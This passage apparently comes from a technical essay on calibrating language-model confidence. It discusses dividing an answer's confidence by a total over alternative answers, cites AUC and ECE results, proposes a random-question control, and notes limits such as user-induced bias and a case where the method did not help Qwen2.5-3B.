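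The gains in AUC are stronger evidence, because lowering every score by the same amount or factor leaves their order, and so the AUC, unchanged. With token probabilities, division alone raised the AUC in all ten of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's settings, for example from 0.817 to 0.853 for Qwen3-8B on trivia. The confidence in the alternatives must therefore add information, beyond the confidence in the main answer, about whether that answer is right.

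But a model that only checks plausibility would show the same gain without being suggestible. For the imaginary model, dividing a confidence of 80% by the total gives 33% where the model can rule out the alternatives (a total of 2.4) and 10% where it can't (a total of 8), which puts the answers in a better order.

Researchers could test how much of the ECE gain comes from lowering scores in general by dividing each confidence by the total from a different, randomly chosen question. This control would lower confidence to a similar degree but remove the information about the particular question. If most of the gain remained, the totals would be improving ECE mainly by lowering confidence overall.

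Dividing each answer's confidence by a shared total also can't remove a bias that favors one answer over the others. If a user has argued for 1980 earlier in the chat, the model's confidence in 1980 may rise more than its confidence in 1990, and division keeps the ratio between them the same. Division corrects for suggestibility only to the extent that presenting a claim raises the model's confidence in every answer by a similar factor.

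Hedna and colleagues also found that division didn't help Qwen2.5-3B. They tried six settings, and the best ECE was 0.257, slightly worse than the 0.247 of the model's plain stated confidence. Either the model's judgments contain too little information about which answers are right, or its overconfidence isn't shared across the answers. We can't tell which from the ECE alone.
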